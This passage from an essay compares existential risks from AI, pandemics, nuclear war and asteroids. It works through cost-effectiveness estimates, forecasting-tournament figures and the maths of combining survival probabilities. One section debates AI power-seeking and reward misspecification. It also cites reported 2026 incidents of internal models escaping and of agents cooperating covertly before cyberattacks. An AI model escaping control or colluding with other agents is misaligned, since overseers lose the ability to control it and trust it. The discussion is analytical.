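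That choice affects the size of AI's lead. The same survey's median estimate was 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic and 5% for extinction from AI. Greaves and MacAskill's figures are 50 times lower than the survey's for AI and 440 times lower for pandemics. Using the survey's numbers for both reduces AI's lead from a factor of 5,500 to about 600.

The cost comparison is even less certain. The $1 billion for AI is "carefully targeted spending", whereas the $250 billion for pandemics would strengthen hospitals and laboratories in general. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the pandemic programme was not chosen with extinction in mind and that its price is at the upper end. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point to much cheaper possibilities. For instance, the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. If targeted biosecurity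 work could also remove 1% of the risk for $1 billion, AI would lead by a factor of 22 on Greaves and MacAskill's probabilities and by 2.5 on the survey's. Nobody has shown that $1 billion would achieve this reduction in either field.

The asteroid estimate is based on Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which costed a hypothetical plan to find and, if necessary, deflect every dangerous asteroid over a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give the result as about $2.50 per life-year. They follow Matheny in assuming that a population of 10 billion would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years, which makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years. At $2.50 each, $100 buys 40 life-years, and dividing 40 by 1.6 × 10¹⁶ gives a Δp of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

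Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects*, updated Matheny's work with newer data and looked mainly at searches astronomers had already carried out. Before those searches, the chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres across would hit the Earth within a century was about 1 in 1.5 million. It is now about 1 in 150 million. Very little of this fall counts towards Δp, because most of it came from learning that no large asteroid was on its way, which did not make the Earth any safer. Newberry credits a search only with the chance that it finds such an asteroid, multiplied by a 1% chance that the impact would have caused extinction and a 5% chance, used as a placeholder, that the warning would have averted the damage.

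Greaves and MacAskill use these inputs and a cost of $71 million to estimate that the past survey lowered extinction risk by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. (Newberry puts the total cost to date at around $600 million, which would reduce that figure to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.) Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion and lower the risk by 1 in 300 billion, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper. That is well over a thousand times less risk reduction per dollar than the past survey achieved at a cost of $71 million, so a funder who looked only at the past survey would badly overestimate what the next $100 could do.

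Greaves and MacAskill had no comparable study for AI, and they write that no hard quantitative evidence exists. Experts tended to put the risk at 1–10%, so Greaves and MacAskill used 0.1% as a very cautious figure. The 1% share of that risk that $1 billion would remove is their own estimate. The largest number in the table therefore has the least evidence behind it, and it is five years old. They called AI safety "extremely neglected" when the only major foundation with AI as a key focus spent under $30 million a year on it. If spending has since grown tenfold, and P and e have not changed, the next dollar removes a tenth as much risk as it did then.

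### Is a problem with one technical solution more tractable?

Rohin Shah favours AI alignment because it may be a single technical problem with a single solution, which is a reason to expect a high e. Preventing nuclear war takes cooperation from many governments every year, and a failure in any year can undo earlier successes. A method for building AI systems that reliably do what people intend would have to be discovered only once, and others could copy it at almost no cost. A research programme with a 10% chance of finding such a method would remove a tenth of the risk in expectation, and few diplomatic efforts could be expected to achieve as much.

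The main weakness of this argument is its assumption that finding a method would remove the risk. A company in a hurry might not use the method. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill list policy work alongside technical research, with the aim of securing cooperation between countries and companies. They also describe a catastrophe in which an authoritarian government builds the first superintelligent AI and uses it to rule the world permanently. The method would not prevent this, because an AI that did exactly what its owner intended would help that government. So a technical solution might remove nearly all the risk of an AI acting against its owner's intentions, but none of the risk of an owner using it to take power.

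A single solution also makes the value of one more researcher harder to judge. An extra person adds little if the field will find the method in time anyway, or if it has no chance of doing so. The extra work is valuable when it could change whether the field succeeds in time, which is difficult for people in the field to know. Pandemic risk has technical remedies too. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend tests that could detect a previously unseen pathogen, and vaccine designs that scientists could quickly adapt to it. Shah's point is a fair reason to raise an estimate of e for AI, though not by a factor of hundreds.

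### More recent prices

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, takes a different route to a figure for AI. (The essay appeared in July 2026, but its author wrote it some years earlier.) Instead of guessing what one researcher achieves, NunoSempere divides the cost of the whole AI safety community by the risk it has removed. The inputs are wide ranges:

- 300 to 10,000 people
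- $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year
- an average of three to seven years' work so far
- between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk removed

NunoSempere's range for the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply a cost of $10 billion, eight times the top of that range.

This is an average over everything the community has done, though, and the next dollar probably removes less risk than the average dollar did. SoGive, which commissioned the work, doubted several of the inputs. NunoSempere also counted only the benefits. The essay raises the possibility that people worried about AI drew attention to how powerful it could become, and so brought in companies that cared less about the danger. If so, some of the money increased the risk, so its Δp was negative.

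NunoSempere distinguishes what it costs to reduce existential risk by a basis point from what that reduction is worth. Open Philanthropy once valued a basis point at about $20 billion, to decide when preventing catastrophe would beat spending on global health. A funder choosing among existential risks should instead care about the lowest price per basis point. By analogy, NunoSempere estimates that good headphones are worth at least $6,000 in better work and mental health, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish.

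Other recent work is about how much to spend on AI alone. Gilson (2026) describes an attempt by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, to calculate how much money should go to safety research. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises his answer as between 1% and 8% of American GDP every year. One commenter on it rightly asked how much risk the model assumes a dollar removes. Even with a good answer, Jones's result would show only that the United States should spend more on AI safety. Ranking AI above pandemics would require the same calculation for pandemics.

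### If governments already spend evenly

In work that became a chapter of the 2025 book *Essays on Longtermism*, Alexandrie and Eden ask what a small donor could add if governments had already divided their money well by their own standards. They don't estimate Δp for each risk.

Suppose that governments care only about people now alive. Let U₀ be the value they place on a world without catastrophe, and Uᵢ the lower value if catastrophe i happens. If they spend mᵢ dollars against it, its probability is Cᵢ(mᵢ), which falls as spending rises, but by less with each dollar. Governments have a fixed budget and want the highest expected value of U. Whenever moving a dollar from one risk to another would do more good, they move it. They stop when the last dollar does equal good everywhere:

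Cᵢ′(mᵢ) × (Uᵢ − U₀) = λ for every catastrophe i.

Here Cᵢ′ is the change in probability from one more dollar, or −Δpᵢ, and λ is the same number for every catastrophe. Now add a philanthropist with a little money who cares about future people as well, and who values the outcomes at W₀ and Wᵢ. A dollar from this person does Cᵢ′(mᵢ) × (Wᵢ − W₀) of good. Substituting for Cᵢ′ from the equation above turns this into

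λ × (Wᵢ − W₀) ÷ (Uᵢ − U₀).

Alexandrie and Eden call the fraction the long-term value ratio. It is roughly the percentage of lives lost in the long run divided by the percentage lost now. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people but reduced the total number of present and future lives by only 5% would have a ratio of 0.5. Recovery lowers the ratio, although one sentence in Alexandrie's online summary has this reversed. For extinction, both percentages are 100. If U₀ and W₀ are set at 1 and both values fall to 0, the ratio is (0 − 1) ÷ (0 − 1) = 1.

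The ratio is 1 whether an asteroid, a virus or an AI system causes the extinction, so at the margin a dollar does equal good against any extinction risk. Every extinction kills the same number of living people, so if governments save equally many of them with the last dollar spent on each risk, that dollar also reduces the probability of extinction by the same amount, Δp. A likely or tractable risk would have attracted money until spending more on it was no better than spending more on the others.

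It is hard to believe that governments have equalised the number of lives an extra dollar saves across these risks. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, counting only the 8 billion people alive now, $1 million spent on preventing extinction saves about 80 lives if spent on AI, 0.015 of a life on pandemics, and 0.00002 on asteroids. The gap between AI and asteroids is a factor of 4 million, which probably reflects both errors in the estimates and a failure by governments to equalise returns.

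There is other evidence that governments don't behave like the ones in the model. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophe even without concern for the far future. Jones's result supports the same conclusion for AI. Spending too little in total would not break the tie, since governments could underspend evenly. But to do that they would need to know roughly what the last dollar achieves against each risk, and a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) suggests that few of their advisers have tried to find out. It describes economists as neglecting human extinction, partly because their standard tools suit risks that people can price. Political support also differs between risks. NunoSempere expects humanity to cooperate far better against an asteroid on a visible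 collision course than against misaligned AI, a pandemic or nuclear war.

Alexandrie and Eden also assume that governments spend something on every risk. If governments spend nothing on a risk, they might have sensibly judged it a poor buy, or they might have overlooked an excellent one. Governments may also adjust their own spending in response to what philanthropists do, which Alexandrie and Eden mention but leave out of the model. If a government withdraws a dollar for every dollar donated, the donation has a Δp of zero.

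The tie is still useful as a challenge. Someone who thinks that one extinction risk is a thousand times better to work on than another should be able to explain why governments, which also want their citizens to survive, have left such a good opportunity untouched. For some risks there is a decent explanation, such as novelty or the difficulty of getting rival countries to cooperate.

### One budget, many severities

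Most real spending protects against several catastrophes at once, but the derivation gives each its own budget. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count the same $250 billion as spending against attacks that kill ten people, outbreaks that kill 100,000, and human extinction, because better laboratories and hospitals would help with all of them.

The amount of risk a dollar removes can break the tie between existential risks even if governments divide their money perfectly. Suppose a health programme and a shelter programme each save 100 present lives per $1 million in expectation, so governments have no reason to move money between them. The health programme saves 99 of its lives by stopping ordinary epidemics and one by preventing extinction, while the shelter programme saves all 100 by preventing extinction. The shelter programme then lowers the probability of extinction a hundred times as much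 per dollar.

Newberry puts the expected deaths over the next century from undiscovered asteroids between one and ten kilometres across at about 16,000. For those above ten kilometres, the figure is about 50, even if an impact would kill all 8 billion people alive, because the chance of an impact is 1 in 150 million. A government that cared only about the living would pay to search for asteroids because of the smaller ones, and would get protection against extinction almost as a by-product. We could therefore infer little about Δp for extinction from the amount it spent.

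How much this matters depends on whether humanity recovers from lesser disasters. If it recovers fully and soon, the 99 lives that the health programme saves from ordinary epidemics make almost no difference to the distant future, so the shelters are about a hundred times better. But in one of Alexandrie and Eden's models, social norms fix the size of families, so a population that loses a tenth of its people stays a tenth smaller. The long-term value ratio is therefore 1 for a disaster of any size, and the two programmes are again equally good. In another model, where parents respond to wages, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the later population by an even larger percentage, and the ratio is highest for disasters that kill roughly 35%. On this tentative calibration, preventing disasters of that size would do more good per dollar than preventing extinction.

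The same model implies that ordinary lifesaving could add many future lives per dollar. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000, and another $40,000 would give the survivor an average share of the world's capital. So $100 buys 0.0022 of a life, which permanently increases a population of 8 billion by a fraction of 2.75 × 10⁻¹³. If the model held indefinitely and the future contained 10²⁴ lives, that would add 275 billion lives, over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics and about a quarter of their figure for AI. Under this model, the size of the future doesn't affect even the comparison between a health programme and an existential-risk programme, because the benefits of both are proportional to it.

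## Estimates of how likely each catastrophe is

Every estimate of Δp begins with P, the probability of the catastrophe, and people who have thought hard about P disagree widely. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected published estimates of the risk that AI ends humanity or its prospects. They ranged from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and the rest arises because researchers asked different people about different outcomes over different periods.

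### Ord's table and the forecasting tournament

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years at one in six. Most of that risk came from AI, at one in ten, and engineered pandemics, at one in 30. Nuclear war and climate change each got one in 1,000, supervolcanoes one in 10,000, and asteroids and comets one in a million. These were one person's considered guesses, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could reverse the order of the top two, since AI could be as low as 3.3% and engineered pandemics as high as 10%, but they could not move nuclear war above engineered pandemics.

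The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on the various risks and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, so for dates after 2030 each participant also predicted what the others would forecast. The organisers scored that prediction instead, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

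In the tournament, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Here are the superforecasters' median answers next to Ord's figures, as Hadshar reports them:

| | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
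| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural hazards, such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

Ord's estimates cover more outcomes than extinction and a period twenty years longer, but these differences explain little of the gap. A nuclear war seems more likely than a plague to leave survivors in lasting ruin, so the wider definition should make the most difference for nuclear war. Yet the two estimates for nuclear war nearly agree, while for engineered pathogens Ord's is 330 times higher.

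The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Dividing their median extinction estimates by their median catastrophe estimates implies that about one AI catastrophe in six would cause extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 and one engineered pandemic in 80. These ratios are rough because medians of separate questions don't combine exactly.

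### Why the experts put pathogens above nuclear war

The tournament's experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters. Their median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 3% from AI, 1% from engineered pathogens and 0.55% from nuclear war. They ranked pathogens above nuclear war, unlike the superforecasters, whose medians were 0.01% for pathogens and 0.074% for nuclear war. The rankings differ because the experts' estimate was about a hundred times the superforecasters' for pathogens but only about seven times for nuclear war. For AI, it was about eight times as high.

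Part of the explanation is who answered. Each expert figure in the tournament is the median among specialists in that field, so the 0.55% came from nuclear specialists and the 1% from biological specialists. No single group of experts compared the two risks and placed pathogens higher. The groups were also small (about 30 specialists answered the AI questions), and people often enter a field because they already think its subject is dangerous.

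The pathogen figures also came from a one-off survey held after the main tournament. The institute's funders worried that a long discussion of engineered pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left those questions out of the tournament. Superforecasters spent months hearing the case for and against extinction from AI, but they answered the pathogen question without a similar debate.

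The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 10,000 and the experts' estimate of 1 in 100 reflect a real disagreement about how well past diseases predict what an engineered one could do. To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, a disease would have to kill, directly or indirectly, more than 99.9999% of humanity. Nothing in history comes close. The Black Death killed perhaps half the population in parts of Europe, and even the deadliest strain of Ebola spares about one patient in ten. Reasoning from past diseases therefore gives a very low number. A biologist may reply that past diseases evolved to spread, not to exterminate, and that a designer could aim for properties that evolution has no reason to combine. Nobody knows whether such a pathogen is possible. Both estimates fall well within the range that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods gave, so the tournament is poor evidence for either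 order.

### Checking the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction. Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat a simple prediction that nothing would change. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with a forecaster's views on long-run risk, so we can't use it to decide whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk from AI.

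Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such tests, superforecasters gave an average of under 10% to what actually happened, and experts about 25%. These low expectations of progress were one reason their estimates of extinction from AI were low. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. Someone who accepts the forecasters' other judgements and corrects only their pessimism about progress should therefore raise their estimates of extinction from AI.

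Reciprocal scores suggest the opposite. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted the other participants' answers gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. Hadshar is rightly cautious about this result. The groups contained only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts, and the superforecasters' high scores came mainly from predicting one another, which may show only that they know one another well.

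The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, with separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress to 2030. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, where "rapid" means systems that match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The panel's work gives no matching figure for extinction.

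### Frequencies, and what survivors can observe

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US government by the research organisation RAND, reviews the research on six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. It covers anything that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide, which is a lower threshold than Ord's or the tournament's, so a threat can meet it and still contribute almost nothing to existential risk. According to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, the report does not identify climate change as existential, because its many harms are mostly local and regional.

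The six threats differ in the evidence available for estimating them. For asteroids, most of the estimate comes from counting. Newberry's figures imply an extinction risk of 1 in 15 billion, based on how often large asteroids hit the Earth and how many of them telescopes have ruled out. Judgement enters only in the last step, a guess about how many such impacts would kill everyone, but that guess affects the result more than one might expect. Ord's estimate of one in a million is also tiny, but it is 15,000 times higher than Newberry's, partly because it includes comets, smaller asteroids and catastrophes short of extinction.

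History also seems to limit the danger from nature as a whole. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been

0.99³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or less than one in ten trillion. At Ord's 0.01% per century, it would have been about 74%. The natural risk must therefore be low, or so it appears.

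Nobody can observe their own extinction, so anyone who estimates the probability of extinction lives in a world where humanity has survived so far, however dangerous that world is. Past survival may therefore provide little evidence about the risk. This observer selection effect could make the past look safer than it was.

How much survivorship bias distorts an estimate depends on the evidence used. The Moon's craters would exist whether or not anyone on Earth had lived to count them, so estimates of asteroid frequency are largely free of the bias. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also mostly unbiased evidence. By the superforecasters' figures, 53 out of 54 nuclear catastrophes would leave survivors, so if such wars were common, nearly everyone looking back would see one. Eighty years is a short record, though, and it provides little evidence about what a large nuclear war would do.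 The bias is greatest for events that would leave no survivors, which might include an AI takeover, but there is no long record of advanced AI for it to distort.

### The dispute over AI

Without a record, people estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for systems that can plan and act in the world. By 2070, Carlsmith thought, there was a 65% chance that building powerful systems of this kind would be possible and affordable. Given that, there was an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that it would be much harder to build systems that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some of them would seek power in ways that did enormous damage. Multiplied together:

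0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%.

Two further premises, that the problem grows until humanity has lost control altogether and that this would be an existential catastrophe, brought the estimate down to about 5%. Each number is a judgement, and the result is proportional to each of them, so changing the 40% to 4% would reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the premises about difficulty and power-seeking. Defenders of both premises usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with quite different goals will all seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad grants that power is useful, but the argument depends on the much stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but he wouldn't rob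 a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise have several goals and refuse to sacrifice all the others to one.

AI systems often learn the wrong goals, but this is not a sufficient answer. One system, rewarded for leaving no tomatoes visibly unwatered, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems are simple, and that one trained on most of what people have written is far less likely to make such mistakes. He told GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

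That exchange is weak evidence. GPT-4o is an old model, and a system that can recite the right answer may still act differently when it has a task to finish. In August 2026, issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) covered the escape of internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and covert cooperation among OpenAI agents before cyberattacks. These incidents involved more than toy systems, and they narrow the gap that Thorstad identifies in the argument. They don't close it, because getting out of a controlled setting is still a long way from seeking permanent control over humanity.

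If Thorstad persuades a reader to divide both disputed probabilities by ten, Carlsmith's estimate falls from 5% to 0.05%, which is below Ord's figure for nuclear war. The philosophical argument therefore directly affects which risk comes first. But it applies only to AI systems that seek power for themselves, and people could still use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately.

Many people who build AI systems give much higher numbers than Thorstad's argument would suggest. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. This personal estimate gives one decade about as much risk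 as Ord gave a century. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low but was worried about later ones that might improve themselves, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). In October Alex Turner, who devised a theorem about power-seeking that Thorstad also criticises, put the ten-year risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

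The press mostly quotes people who are alarmed, so such figures do not represent the field as a whole. Surveys show less alarm, but their results are hardly reassuring. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate among thousands of AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, most apparently did not name the existential threat. These results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something more immediate, such as misinformation.

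The journalist Amanda Shendruk argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that no data support the percentages and that they lend scientific authority to a guess. Axios adds that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. This is a serious problem for ranking risks, because a 10% that means "quite possible, but I can't say" is hard to compare with a figure for asteroids that began with a count of craters.

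Hubinger's worry also depends on a disputed prediction about self-improvement. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery, but sees nothing close to a process that sustains itself without people. Klainerman compares this to chemistry, where after seventy years researchers can make many components of a living cell but still can't make a cell. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks current systems' skill at programming, mathematics and research makes self-improvement plausible, and notes that companies are beginning to pursue it. The comparison with chemistry seems weak, since AI companies start from systems that already do some of the work. Conitzer also argues that there is no clear framework yet for judging how self-improvement would turn out, which is a reason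 to distrust precise estimates in either direction.

### Should better evidence count in a risk's favour?

A funder might prefer to focus on threats that have done great harm before. An asteroid helped to wipe out the dinosaurs, disease has driven some animal species extinct, and wars and famines have killed tens of millions of people within a few years. With AI, it is unclear even how a catastrophe would happen. On this view, if two risks look equally large, money should go to the one with better evidence behind it, which in practice would shift funds from AI towards asteroids and supervolcanoes.

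People have been predicting the end of the world for a very long time and have a poor record. Anyone who picks the highest of many rough estimates will also tend to pick one that is too high, because upward errors help put an estimate at the top. This bias grows as the estimates get rougher.

Defenders of expected value reply that P already includes the doubt. A funder who thinks AI risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should use the average, about 5%. Lowering that figure because the evidence is weak would count the same weakness twice. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons similarly. He doesn't know how worried to be, and joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute for that reason. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million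 lives in expectation. This calculation shows why uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring a risk, though it assumes the 0.1% figure, which a sceptic would want to see justified.

The reply is correct if P has already been adjusted for weak evidence, but many published figures may not have been. Suppose a funder's starting guess for an unfamiliar extinction risk is 0.01% and an argument then yields 10%, each give or take a factor of ten. The two deserve equal weight, so the adjusted estimate is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, or about 0.3%. If the argument had been reliable to within a few percent, the estimate would have stayed close to 10%. (The starting guess is invented, and a different one would give a different answer.) Evidence quality therefore matters a great deal, but only through its effect on P, so well-studied risks need no separate bonus.

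A probability of 0.3% for AI would be only three times Ord's figure for nuclear war, so weak evidence could plausibly change the order of those two. But it would still be tens of millions of times the risk from large undiscovered asteroids. Excellent evidence shows that the danger from these asteroids is very small.

### Which rankings survive

Ord's table and the median forecasts of both superforecasters and experts rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction or existential catastrophe, three to five times as likely as the next risk. Greaves and MacAskill also rank it first, though their figures are much lower. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tournament's background material quoted both Ord and Carlsmith, and a reader convinced by Thorstad could reasonably rank nuclear war higher. Ord and the superforecasters both rank asteroids and other natural hazards below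 AI and nuclear war, and that ordering is the least likely to change.

The organisers also asked participants in the tournament to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. But when asked to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, the superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answer. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which is a judgement about neglectedness rather than P.

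Estimates differ on whether nuclear war or an engineered pathogen is the more likely catastrophe. Ord and the biological specialists rate pathogens as more likely, Ord by a factor of 33, while the superforecasters rate nuclear war as seven times more likely. The superforecasters also reverse their ranking of AI and nuclear war when asked about the death of a tenth of humanity instead of nearly all of it.

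## How several risks combine into one chance of survival

Ord and the forecasters gave each catastrophe its own probability, but humanity has to survive all of them. Two risks are independent if the occurrence of one makes the other neither more nor less likely. For independent risks, the chance of surviving everything is the product of the chances of surviving each. Write Pᵢ for the probability of catastrophe i and sᵢ for the probability of avoiding it, which is 1 − Pᵢ. Overall survival is then

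S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

On Ord's figures, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI and a 96.7% chance of avoiding one from an engineered pandemic. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.967, or 87%, so the combined risk is 13%. Adding the two risks gives slightly more, 13.3%, because it counts twice the cases in which both catastrophes would have struck. (Real risks are not fully independent, since a great war, for example, could worsen several at once.)

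The chance of surviving several threats shrinks quickly as the chances of surviving each are multiplied together. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on how long civilisations last, assumes no knowledge of each threat, so the share of civilisations that survive it is equally likely to be anything from none to all. On average, half survive each threat, and the chance of surviving N threats is 2⁻ᴺ. That is one in 16 for four threats and about one in a thousand for ten. The calculation illustrates the effect of multiplication well, but it is a poor forecast because the answer depends on how finely the threats are divided. Counting natural and engineered pandemics as two threats instead of one would halve the calculated chance of survival, even though the actual danger would be the same.

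### What lowering one risk is worth

Suppose there are two risks, and a programme lowers P₁ by Δp₁. Overall survival rises from s₁ × s₂ to (s₁ + Δp₁) × s₂, a gain of

Δp₁ × s₂.

With more than two risks, the chance of surviving all the others replaces s₂. The discount applies because preventing a pandemic saves the future only if nothing else destroys it.

The discount is smaller for the larger risk. Suppose P₁ is 30% and P₂ is 5%. Cutting P₁ by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.95 of a point, because humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the other risk. Cutting P₂ by one point raises it by only 0.70 of a point, so the same reduction is worth about a third more against the larger risk. V still cancels, but a funder comparing the two risks needs to multiply Δp₁ ÷ Δp₂ by s₂ ÷ s₁.

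Conservation planners use the same arithmetic when they protect several species at once. Suppose one plan gives two species survival chances of 100% and 60%, and another gives both 80%. Someone who wants as many species as possible to survive will add the chances and find the plans equal. Someone who needs both species to survive will multiply them and prefer the second plan, by 64% to 60%. *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* (2008) explains that multiplying tends to favour even chances of survival, while adding generally does not. A conservationist can choose either goal, but the chances of surviving existential risks have to be multiplied, because humanity needs to survive all of them.

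Because the chances of surviving each risk are multiplied together, it is also harder to say how much of the danger comes from each source. Ord calls the combined figure total existential risk, and EA Forum's *Total existential risk* describes comparing particular risks by how much they contribute to it. Two independent risks of 50% each, for example, leave humanity a 25% chance of survival. Eliminating either one raises that chance by 25 points to 50%, and then eliminating the other raises it by a further 50 points to 100%. The total risk was 75%, but if each risk's contribution is measured by removing that risk alone, the contributions are only 25 points each, or 50 in total.

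So progress against one risk makes progress against the others more valuable, even though returns usually diminish within a single field. A biosecurity researcher, for example, has a reason beyond the obvious one to hope that AI safety succeeds, because its success would make biosecurity work more valuable.

### How to divide a budget

Spending changes the survival probabilities, so the best place for the first dollar may not be the best place for the last. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best division for a simple case. Spending an amount vᵢ on risk i raises the chance of surviving it from sᵢ to

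sᵢ + aᵢ × vᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the risk's responsiveness (the paper calls it "addressability"), meaning how much one unit of money lowers the catastrophe's probability. Each unit spent on a risk lowers its probability by the same amount, and the budget is too small to eliminate any risk.

The best division depends on one number for each risk, its survival probability divided by its responsiveness:

cᵢ = sᵢ ÷ aᵢ.

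Elga and colleagues call this number "complacency". A high value is a reason to leave the risk alone, either because humanity will probably survive it or because money does little about it. If a funder has already spent vᵢ on a risk, the next unit of money multiplies overall survival by

1 + 1 ÷ (cᵢ + vᵢ).

The next unit should therefore go wherever cᵢ + vᵢ is lowest. In practice, a funder spends on the risk with the lowest complacency until cᵢ + vᵢ has risen to the level of the next lowest, then spends equally on those two until they reach a third, and carries on until the money runs out. If the budget is T and k risks end up with money, each of them gets

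vᵢ = T ÷ k + (c̄ − cᵢ),

where c̄ is the average complacency of those k risks. This is an equal share, adjusted upwards for risks with below-average complacency and downwards for the rest. The number k is the largest for which all k amounts are positive.

In a simple example, the budget is 1 and humanity has a 0.80 chance of surviving risk 1 and a 0.95 chance of surviving risk 2. Both risks have a responsiveness of 0.04, so spending the whole budget on either one would raise the chance of surviving it by four percentage points. The complacencies are 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 20 for risk 1 and 0.95 ÷ 0.04 = 23.75 for risk 2. Spending the whole budget on risk 1 raises its level only to 21, which is still below 23.75, so risk 2 gets nothing. The chance of surviving both risks is then 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.798, compared with 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 if the whole budget went to risk 2.

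If both dangers are instead much worse and much easier to reduce, with survival probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 and a responsiveness of 0.5 each, the complacencies are 0.4 and 0.8. The first 0.4 of the budget goes to risk 1, which closes the gap between the complacencies, and the two risks share the remaining 0.6 equally. Risk 1 therefore gets 0.7 and risk 2 gets 0.3. Humanity then has a 0.55 chance of surviving each risk and a 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 chance of surviving both.

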